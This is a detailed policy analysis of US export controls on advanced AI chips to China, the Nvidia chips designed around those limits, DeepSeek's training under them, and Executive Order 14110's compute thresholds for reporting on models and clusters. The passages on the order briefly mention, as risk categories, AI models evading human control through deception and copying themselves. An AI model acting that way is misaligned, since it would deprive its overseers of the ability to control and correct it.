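American companies already needed a licence to sell to the 28 organizations, and the rule extended that requirement to many more foreign-made goods. Seven of the 28 were national supercomputing centers. Others, including Phytium, Higon and Sugon, designed processors or built computers. Four were universities, among them the National University of Defense Technology.

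Six others were SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek and Intellifusion, which were AI companies known for recognizing faces or speech, and Dahua, which made surveillance cameras. They had little to do with supercomputers. The US government had put most of them on the list in October 2019, citing their role in repressing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. BIS continued to consider some license applications for five of them case by case, such as those for goods needed to detect or treat infectious disease. It presumed denial for all other applications.

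### Licences, exceptions and expected paperwork

BIS also applied the presumption of denial to advanced chips for every other buyer in China. The rule made no exception for hospitals, universities or private companies that could show a civilian purpose. Three narrow licence exceptions remained, mainly for repairs and software updates to equipment that had reached China legally, and for shipments by the US government for its own use. BIS also required a licence for chips that met the 3A090 performance limits but were classified elsewhere because of their encryption functions.

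BIS exempted "deemed exports" from the new China licence requirements for chips and equipment. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States normally counts as a deemed export to that person's home country. Because of the exemption, an American chip designer could keep its Chinese engineers on the same projects without applying for new licences. Goods already on their way on 7 October could be delivered until 7 November. Until 7 April 2023, companies from most countries outside China could keep using Chinese plants to assemble and test advanced chips for customers elsewhere.

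The Bureau of Industry and Security published estimates of the extra licence applications it expected each year:

| Control | Extra applications |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips, computers containing them and related technology | 1,600 |
| Supercomputer end use | 5 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 50 |
| Goods for Chinese chip and equipment factories | 25 |
| Activities of US persons | 5 |

These add up to 1,685, but BIS gave a total of 1,700 and did not explain how it arrived at the figures. The 1,600 suggests that officials expected many companies to apply for chip licences despite the presumption of denial. The figure for supercomputers may be only five because sellers who knew their goods were for a supercomputer could expect a refusal and had little reason to apply. Many likely buyers were also already on the Entity List, so their suppliers needed licences anyway.

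The estimates cover paperwork, at about half an hour per application, but not lost sales. BIS classed the rule as a military and foreign affairs matter, which exempted it from the usual review for major regulations. The law also did not require a public comment period, so BIS did not have to analyze the effect on small businesses.

### Chip factories and American workers

The rest of the rule was meant to stop China from making the restricted chips itself. A new classification, 3B090, covered certain machines for depositing thin layers of metal and other materials on silicon wafers. A separate end-use control required a licence for anything subject to US export rules, down to the most ordinary tool, if the exporter knew that it would help develop or make chips at a Chinese factory with any of these capabilities:

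- Logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with transistors that are not flat.
- Flash memory with at least 128 layers.
- Working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed, of 18 nanometers or less.

BIS also required "US persons" to get a licence before helping such factories with goods that were not otherwise under US jurisdiction. The law firm Covington (2022) explained that the term includes US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world. An American engineer employed by a Chinese company could therefore need a licence to service a machine that had no American parts. Berkeley Lab told its staff that these restrictions resembled sanctions. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and that an engineer could not be expected to find out which chips would.

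### What BIS said the controls were for

The formal "reason for control" for the chips was regional stability. BIS imposed the restriction without US allies, but promised to replace it with a multilateral one if an international export control group adopted controls on the same technology.

The rule's background section raises concerns about weapons design, military decision-making and AI surveillance. The military uses BIS listed included logistics and autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS also quoted a US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

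In this account, AI makes the Chinese state more capable. BIS noted that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and said it wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for uses contrary to US interests. But AI was not essential to the official case. BIS's *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022), a notice released with the rule, listed the dangers as weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses, and did not mention AI.

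Neither document discusses AI accidents, developers losing control of AI systems, or criminals and terrorists misusing those systems. The rule lists "anti-terrorism" as a reason for controlling the chips, but this is an old licensing category that restricts sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS did not suggest that advanced AI could be dangerous in the hands of an American company or an allied government. The rule sets no safety condition that a buyer in China could meet to get the chips.

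The three concerns also fit different parts of the rule. Weapons simulation relies on 64-bit arithmetic, which the supercomputer definition measures. The A100's 64-bit performance falls far short of the 3A090 threshold of 4,800, so the threshold makes more sense as a way of limiting AI for military decisions and surveillance. Although BIS described nuclear and missile work at greater length, the threshold is mainly a control on AI hardware.

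### The dispute over its aim

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), called the measures "targeted updates" that restricted high-end chips used in military applications. Lawyers explaining them to exporters took a different view. Covington described a "new approach to technology containment" and linked it to Jake Sullivan's September speech. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) predicted damage to the Chinese chip and supercomputer industries, which it said "was clearly the point".

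China's government also saw the rule as an attack on its industry. The day after its release, the foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. On 12 December, China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to settle national security matters.

The rule's text partly supports the official description. Chinese companies could still buy V100s and other chips below the limits, and factories making older generations of chips could still buy most equipment. BIS's argument about military-civil fusion also responds to the complaint that the rule covered civilian buyers, and the National University of Defense Technology's purchases under another name support that argument.

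But the aim of keeping chips from the military explains only part of the rule. BIS could have offered case-by-case review to Chinese buyers willing to accept inspections, but did not. It did offer such review to some chip factories in China, if their owners had headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. A South Korean company and a Chinese one could therefore run similar plants in China under different licensing policies. Beijing's greater influence over Chinese companies might justify the difference, but BIS also wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to US interests.

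BIS's stated purposes were military and political, and there is no good reason to think they were a pretext. BIS pursued them by trying to hold back a whole industry, including civilian companies, and the rule's text shows that officials understood this when they wrote it. How much the controls slowed Chinese AI depended first on how chip designers responded to the two numerical thresholds in 3A090.

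## The workaround chips and the October 2023 revision

A month after the October 2022 rule, Nvidia had a version of the A100, called the A800, that it could sell to China without a licence. The A800 calculates as fast as the A100, but Nvidia slowed its links to other chips from 600 gigabytes per second to 400, below the bandwidth limit in 3A090.

Nvidia did the same to the H100 in 2023 to make the H800. The H800's links run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The H800 is as fast as the H100 at 16-bit calculations, so its score is about 16,000, more than three times the limit of 4,800.

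Nvidia also cut the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. It probably did so because of the supercomputer control. An H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them in one hall would reach 100 petaflops and meet the control's definition of a supercomputer.

### Training with slower links

The links that Nvidia slowed connect the chips inside a server, which usually holds eight. Chips in different servers communicate over a separate network, which was already slower. In DeepSeek's cluster, each H800 can send 200 gigabytes per second to other chips in the same server (about 160 in practice) but only 50 to chips in other servers (about 40 in practice). A large training run uses hundreds of servers, so the network between them often limits training more than the links inside each one.

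How much a developer loses from slow links inside the server depends on how it divides the work among chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculation for every layer of the model and must exchange results at each layer, which takes very fast links. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles a few consecutive layers and passes on only its final output. A developer with slow links can rely less on tensor parallelism and more on pipeline parallelism.

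DeepSeek worked around the H800's reduced link speed when it trained V3, a language model released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the chips. Its engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because of the slower links. They also designed the model to send less data between servers. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. For each token, the model chooses 8 of 256 "experts", small networks stored on different chips. If the eight experts were in eight servers, the token would have to cross the slow network eight times, so DeepSeek restricted the choice to experts in at most four servers. The cluster sends the token once to each server, and the faster internal links carry it to the right chips.

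Communication between servers would still have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a schedule called DualPipe that overlaps the two, so that the chips calculate on one batch of data while they transmit results for another. DeepSeek reports that nearly all of the communication took place during calculation. However, up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units handled communication during training, which left fewer for calculation. A cluster of H100s would probably have had to set aside some units too, because its servers would have used the same kind of network.

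The published totals make it possible to check how busy the chips were. The main training stage used 14.8 trillion tokens, and Zhao and colleagues put the work at about 250 billion operations per token:

14.8 × 10^12 × 250 × 10^9 = 3.7 × 10^24 operations

This stage took 2.664 million chip-hours. At the H800's 16-bit peak rate, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so utilization was about 39 percent, which is normal for a large run. This figure somewhat overstates utilization, because V3 did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak rate is twice as high.

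Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek valued these at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure leaves out earlier research and test runs.

The number of chips seems to have limited DeepSeek more than the speed of the links between them did. Its network had room for 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000, "due to policy and regulatory constraints" that its engineers did not name. Training V3 took about an eighth of the compute in the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days.

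DeepSeek reported all these figures itself, and its engineers are unusually capable, so other Chinese developers may have lost more performance. But more than a year before V3 appeared, BIS had decided that the bandwidth limit was too easy to work around.

### Performance density

On 17 October 2023 BIS rewrote 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that some chips below the old limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the bandwidth condition and kept the product of speed and bit length, now with a more precise definition and the name total processing performance (TPP). It then added a second measure:

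performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. According to CSET, which analyzed more than 100 chips under the new rule, the die area includes all logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors but excludes separate memory stacks.

The rule has two tiers:

| Classification | Limits | Data-center chips for China |
|---|---|---|
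| 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notification to BIS |

The published speeds and die sizes of four Nvidia chips give these results:

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Requirement for China in the 2023 rule |
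|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Notification |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |

The A800 and H800 have the same scores as the A100 and H100, so both now needed a licence. Rhodium Group's *All In* points out that BIS set the density limit of 5.92 just under the A100's 6.04. Rhodium thought the new limits also caught Intel's Gaudi2, another chip with a version for China. The rule was to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement already applied to its fastest data-center chips.

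BIS introduced density to stop Chinese companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", which a limit on TPP alone cannot do. If a manufacturer divided the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer could link three of them to match the original's performance. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would need a licence. A manufacturer would have to divide the H100 into ten chips to get the TPP of each below 1,600. Mounting several small chips on one circuit board does not avoid the rule either, because exporters have to calculate the TPP of the whole board.

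BIS could have lowered the TPP limit to 1,600 for all chips, but CSET notes that this would have covered old data-center and ordinary gaming chips. The V100, for example, has a TPP of 2,000, but its die is 815 square millimetres, so its performance density is only about 2.5 and it stayed outside both tiers.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

A manufacturer can also lower a chip's density by disabling part of a large die. Nvidia designed the H20 this way for China after the 2023 rule. The H20 has the same area of silicon as the H100 but only 15 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed, or 148 trillion operations per second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400. A chip with that TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 3.2, and the H20 has 814. The H20 is therefore close to the fastest unrestricted data-center chip that Nvidia could have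 made from a single die of that size.

With the bandwidth condition gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the chip faster memory than the standard H100, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35.

Fast memory matters most when a model generates text. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read all the parameters involved from memory. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 21. Memory speed therefore limits the H20 to about 57 tokens per second and the H100 to about 48. With many users at once, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, and the H100's faster arithmetic gives it the advantage again.

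BIS did not explain why it left memory bandwidth out. It had also excluded memory traffic from the 2022 test, and its stated concern in 2023 was training. Training processes a lot of text each time a chip reads the model's parameters from memory, so it depends more on arithmetic than generating text does. TPP was therefore a reasonable measure of a chip's usefulness for training.

That distinction later became less clear. Developers now partly use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. During this training, the model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the speed of generating these attempts as a critical bottleneck. A chip that is good at producing text is therefore also useful for training, which made the H20 more valuable than its TPP suggested. The US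 government did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

### Gaming chips and the notification exception

The RTX 4090's specifications put it in the upper tier, but people mostly buy it to play video games. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers. It created a licence exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, for non-data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and for data-center chips in the lower tier.

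To use the exception for China, an exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale, and can refuse it. The exception does not cover military buyers. CSET called it an expedited licence and noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard the agencies would apply. Nvidia avoided the review by making a slower RTX 4090 for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP just under 4,800.

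Whether a chip counts as a data-center product depends on its features, such as sockets for fast connections, and on how the seller advertises it. Advertising is weak evidence of how buyers will use a chip, since they can also install gaming cards in servers.

### More countries and a headquarters test

The 2022 chip controls applied to China and Macau. BIS was concerned that Chinese companies were getting chips through other countries or using them in data centers abroad. In October 2023 it therefore extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It chose them from existing lists of countries that raised concerns about national security or missile technology or were under a US arms embargo. Israel and Cyprus were on those lists, but BIS left them out because they were also on a list of friendly countries.

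For most of the new countries BIS intended to approve applications, so the requirement worked mainly as a check on where chips were going. The outcome depended on who owned the buyer. If its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent company, were in China or another country under an arms embargo, it needed a licence for upper-tier data-center chips anywhere in the world. CSET described this as the first time BIS had used a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. Its examples and the rule give these results:

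| Buyer | H100 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Company in China | Likely denial | Notification |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia | Likely denial | No licence |
| French company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia | Likely approval | No licence |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Case-by-case review | No licence |
| German company in Germany | No licence | No licence |

BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centers abroad to train AI models. But the new test covered only companies that acquired chips, so a Chinese developer could still rent chips from an American or European cloud company that its own subsidiary could not buy.

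### Answers to the public comments

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered them under 78 topics. It accepted many of the technical complaints. Exporters had objected that "operations" had no agreed definition in the industry, so two companies could calculate different scores for similar chips. BIS agreed that the formula was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practical guide, but after consulting a committee of technical advisers, it decided to rewrite the definition.

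The 2022 rule also covered any listed product that met the 3A090 limits, even under a different classification, and companies said that their compliance systems could not handle this. BIS responded by identifying nine classifications that could contain such products and adding a separate paragraph to each, so that exporters could label the products clearly. The new text contained mistakes. In one answer, for example, BIS wrote that it was keeping the bandwidth measure, although the revised limits do not include it.

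BIS was less willing to reconsider the purpose of the controls. One commenter argued that most Chinese weapons used older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some did, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons needed advanced chips. Another commenter warned that foreign manufacturers would replace American parts and software to escape US jurisdiction. BIS promised to watch for this but refused to narrow the foreign direct product rules. A third said the controls had given Chinese suppliers of materials a significant boost. BIS acknowledged the risk and asked the public for information about what Chinese companies could make.

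BIS had expected the controls to bring 1,700 extra licence applications a year, but reported in its answers that the first year had brought fewer. It now expected 3,000 notifications a year under the new exception. It also defended acting without a long delay in 2022, arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

The comments BIS received explain the clearer definitions better than they explain the removal of the bandwidth test. BIS's summaries of them do not discuss the A800 or H800, and the bureau said it had also relied on public reporting and the intelligence community. Nvidia's products had already made the test's weakness obvious. Rhodium Group saw the revision as a warning to chip designers that BIS would eventually restrict any fast chip they developed for China. Nvidia still thought such a chip worth making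 and developed the H20.

### Frontier models enter the rule

In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated AI as one of several military uses of computing. Its explanation of the 2023 revision centred on large AI models. BIS wrote that "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

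BIS also referred to "frontier AI models" and listed their possible military uses, including guiding hypersonic weapons, recognizing targets and carrying out cyberattacks. It described the revised chip limits as a way to control chips for AI training, and asked how to narrow them to chips that raised concerns about training large-scale AI systems. It also asked whether its definition of a supercomputer would increasingly cover commercial data centers with no connection to foreign governments. These passages are direct evidence that the purpose of the chip controls had moved toward frontier AI.

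Thirteen days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which also used the term "dual-use foundation model". Officials in the same administration must have been preparing both documents at about the same time. The shared term shows that export control and domestic AI policy now had a common concern, but it doesn't show which group of officials took the term from the other.

The danger BIS described was still mainly what China's military and security services could do with AI. It came closest to a broader view when it replied only "BIS agrees" to a commenter who supported the 2022 rule because unmonitored AI and supercomputers could fall into the wrong hands and threaten the whole world.

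BIS ended with questions that went beyond chip sales. It asked for ideas on hardware that could not be combined for large training runs, and for advice on cloud customers who develop dual-use foundation models. It also asked cloud companies how they would recognize such customers. BIS suggested that rules might apply to models above "certain thresholds of parameter count, training compute, and/or training data", but gave no numbers. TPP could not be used to set these thresholds because it measures the speed of a single chip.

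## Training-compute reporting under Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which mostly directed federal agencies to write guidelines and studies on AI. Section 4.2 also required some private companies to report to the government, and it used computing power to determine which ones. Sastry and colleagues note that until then, the government usually learned about a new advanced model when its developer announced it.

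### What companies had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The October 2022 chip rule contained nothing like the third example. A model met the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

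Developers had to report on three subjects:

- Training runs under way or planned, and how the company protected them from attack.
- Who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected those.
- The results of "red-team" tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could replicate itself, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or help non-state groups obtain biological weapons.

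Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they did not develop AI models.

Section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. In *Biden Administration Passes Sweeping Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a client summary from the law firm Skadden, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues wrote that developers had to conduct tests before release, but the order's text only required them to report test results.

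### The thresholds

A company can argue about whether its model poses a "serious risk", so the order added numbers. It told the Secretary to define technical conditions for reporting after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to:

- Models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations.
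- Clusters in a single data center, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

A cluster at the third threshold could reach the first in less than two weeks at full speed:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A computing cluster at the order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 29 days, at a realistic 40 percent utilization, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them. The 20,000-chip system that Amazon had announced would have reached a fifth of the cluster threshold.

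The order did not specify a number format. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so 50,000 chips would be enough to reach the cluster threshold, and using Nvidia's "sparse" rate would halve that number again. BIS's chip measure, total processing performance, avoids most of this ambiguity because it includes the bit length. The format matters less for the model threshold, because training a given model on the same amount of text takes about as many operations at 8 bits as at 16.

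A developer could also cross the model threshold with a much smaller cluster by training for longer. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent utilization would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, so 256 H100s could reach it in 11 days. The order gave no reason for the lower threshold, but it fits the concern about small specialized models. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues found one model that appeared to exceed the biological threshold and no publicly known model that exceeded 10^26 operations.

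The order's connection speed of 100 gigabits per second applied to the network between machines. This is 12.5 gigabytes per second, a quarter of the speed at which each chip in DeepSeek's cluster could send data to other servers. Machines also counted as connected if a chain of fast links joined them indirectly. A large AI cluster would normally have met this requirement, but a collection of ordinary office servers might not have.

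### Where 10^26 came from

The order does not explain why it set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The threshold was high enough to exclude the models already on the market. Epoch AI, a research organization, has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Sastry and colleagues describe the threshold as a way to capture future models.

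The same figure had appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and others from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They wanted a legal definition of models that might have dangerous capabilities, and suggested that regulators could include any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10^26 operations. They argued that this test is simple and objective, that developers can apply it before training begins, and that the cost of compute makes it hard to evade. They also proposed that developers register with and report to the government, and discussed licensing.

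The paper and the order specify the same number, unit and type of model, so the order's drafters probably knew of the proposal, although they cited no source. They could also have arrived at 10^26 on their own, since it is the first power of ten above the estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

Both documents measured models by training compute. Amodei and Hernandez and the scaling-law researchers had already done this in work unrelated to export licensing.

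The order's reporting requirements resemble voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies promised to test new models before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks with governments. The tests were to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability of models to copy themselves, which section 4.2 of the order also covers. The commitments applied to models more powerful than those already released. The order made the reporting part compulsory and added a compute threshold, which the commitments lacked.

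### The Defense Production Act

The requirement to report on models and clusters relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President prepare American industry to supply the national defense. It also lets him demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of industry's capabilities. Presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS, and BIS had long used it to survey defense suppliers.

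When BIS proposed permanent reporting rules in the Federal Register (2024), it explained why AI developers' safety tests mattered to defense supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. The government therefore needed to know who was developing these models, whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them, and whether they were reliable, since an error in military equipment could kill someone. BIS said the government also had to prepare defense companies for the possibility that adversaries or non-state groups would use AI to develop weapons.

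Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, challenged this use of the Defense Production Act at a Commerce budget hearing in June 2024, saying Congress had meant it for wartime supply. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, attacked the policy in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), which reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied by citing other uses of the act, such as for semiconductors.

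His objection is weak against a one-time survey, because the act expressly authorizes studies of industry and does not limit them to wartime. It is stronger against a permanent duty to report on matters such as self-replication, which concern public safety at least as much as military supply. The act also helps explain why section 4.2 required only reporting, since the power BIS relied on allowed it to collect information but not to forbid a training run.

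### The quarterly reporting proposal

BIS proposed the permanent rules on 11 September 2024 and took comments for a month. The rules would have required a company to email BIS if it had crossed a threshold in the past quarter or planned to do so within six months of the notice's due date. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. After its last reportable activity, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

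The reporting requirement covered US citizens, residents and companies, the foreign branches of those companies, and anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 had to report, that would be about 330 hours each.

BIS kept the figure of 10^26 for models and planned a separate survey for biological ones. It changed the cluster definition in several ways:

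- The required connection speed rose from over 100 gigabits per second to over 300.
- The machines no longer had to be in a single data center.
- Companies had to leave out sparse rates when they calculated capacity.
- One multiplication followed by one addition counted as two operations.

BIS did not give reasons for the first two changes. The higher speed excluded clusters with slower networks, and dropping the single-site condition closed a gap in the order. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings, joined by a 400-gigabit network, would have been below the order's threshold at each site. Under the proposal, the two buildings would have counted as one cluster above the threshold.

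The last two changes removed much of the doubt about how to count. The rule of six operations per parameter per token already counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as do the speeds that manufacturers publish. A developer who counted the pair as one could have halved its reported total. But BIS left the number format open, so the same H100 cluster could still have had two different capacities, depending on the format.

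The proposal's new wording for models left unclear whether to add together the operations used in different stages of training. The order applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposal applied to a "training run" of that size. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including the initial training and later fine-tuning. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning might have argued that neither run crossed the limit, even though the model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 in total.

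### Customers of cloud companies

Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could assist in malicious cyber activity. Providers would have to obtain the same reports from foreign companies that resold their services.

These provisions had a different legal basis from the reports by developers. President Biden's letter to Congress invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015 (White House, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). President Trump had used the same emergency on 19 January 2021 to order the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The department sought public comment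 on that plan in September 2021, more than a year before the chip controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two tasks in its 29 January proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Each provider would have to collect a customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would then have to verify the identity of foreign customers, including individuals who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. BIS could exempt a provider that followed good security practices. It could also restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign users or countries after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

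Commenters on the 2021 plan had warned that skilled attackers would evade identity checks and that compliance would be expensive. BIS made some concessions, leaving out national identification numbers because checking them would be too burdensome.

The AI part depended on a threshold that BIS left for later. The order's temporary definition covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Suppose a Chinese developer rented all 10,000 H100s in a Virginia data center. The provider would have to check the customer's identity. But under the temporary definition it would not have to report the training run, however long it lasted, because the cluster would have only a tenth of the required capacity.

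BIS also decided that the foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company did not count as a US provider. Chinese developers could therefore avoid the rule by renting chips abroad, a practice BIS had worried about in October 2023.

### What companies reported

Without waiting for the permanent rules, BIS sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Raimondo described the survey more broadly than the order's thresholds, saying in *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants*, an article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model".

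In a statement marking the order's first anniversary, the Department of Commerce said that developers had notified it of their safety test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. It did not name the developers or say how many had reported.

The survey probably covered some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In September 2024 BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so a survey limited to models above it would have produced few or no test results. Companies may also have sent results for models still in development.

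The public cannot judge how useful the reports were. The Defense Production Act requires the government to keep such information confidential unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. MuckRock's *AI disclosures* includes a public-records request for the submissions of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other companies that reported, but the confidentiality rule gave the department a strong reason to withhold them.

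Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had not finalized either proposal by then. The confirmed result of section 4.2 is therefore at least one round of compulsory reports by an unknown number of companies. BIS kept its general power to survey industry under the 1950 act, and Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers remained in force.

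### The same agency, under different laws

BIS wrote the chip controls and both of the proposals that followed the order. The senior officials overlapped too. Thea Kendler signed the reporting proposal as Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, the official in charge of export licensing.

But there were other reasons to give BIS this work, and the powers behind both the industrial surveys and the cloud proposal would have existed without the October 2022 rule. A separate office in the bureau handled industrial surveys under its own regulations. The cloud proposal went to a program on foreign threats to communications technology, which became part of BIS in 2022, according to WTTL's *BIS Cloud KYC Rule Proposed*.

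When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the reporting proposal, its head, Alan Estevez, said in a press release that it would build on the bureau's "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys". Kendler said it would help identify capabilities at the frontier of AI research. Although both officials had worked on the chip controls, neither mentioned them in these statements.

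The proposals borrowed one legal concept, "knowledge", directly from export control. The reporting proposal cites the definition in the EAR, and BIS described the cloud proposal's definition as similar. Under the cloud proposal's definition, a provider could not escape its duties by avoiding questions about a customer. This is a documented link to the export control system, but the EAR definition is much older than the chip controls.

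BIS's experience with chips probably helped it write the cluster rules, since few other agencies had worked on the subject. This is still an inference from timing and staffing.

### How the rules counted

The order's cluster threshold looks less like the 3A090 test for chips than like the October 2022 definition of a supercomputer. Both definitions combine a theoretical capacity with a test of whether the machines are close enough to work together:

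| | Supercomputer control, 2022 | Cluster reporting, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10^17 operations per second at 64 bits, or twice that at 32 bits | 10^20 operations per second, format not specified |
| Closeness | Within 41,600 cubic feet | In one data center, linked at over 100 gigabits per second |
| H100s needed | About 1,500 at 64 bits | About 100,000 at 16 bits |
| Consequence | Licence requirement for suppliers, with presumption of denial | Report by the owner |

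The order and the supercomputer rule use different tests of how closely machines are connected, and each test suits the people who had to apply it, since the owner of a cluster, unlike an exporter, knows how fast its links are. The resemblance between the two does not prove that the order was modeled on the supercomputer rule, because any definition of a large training cluster would need some measure of capacity and some way to exclude scattered machines.

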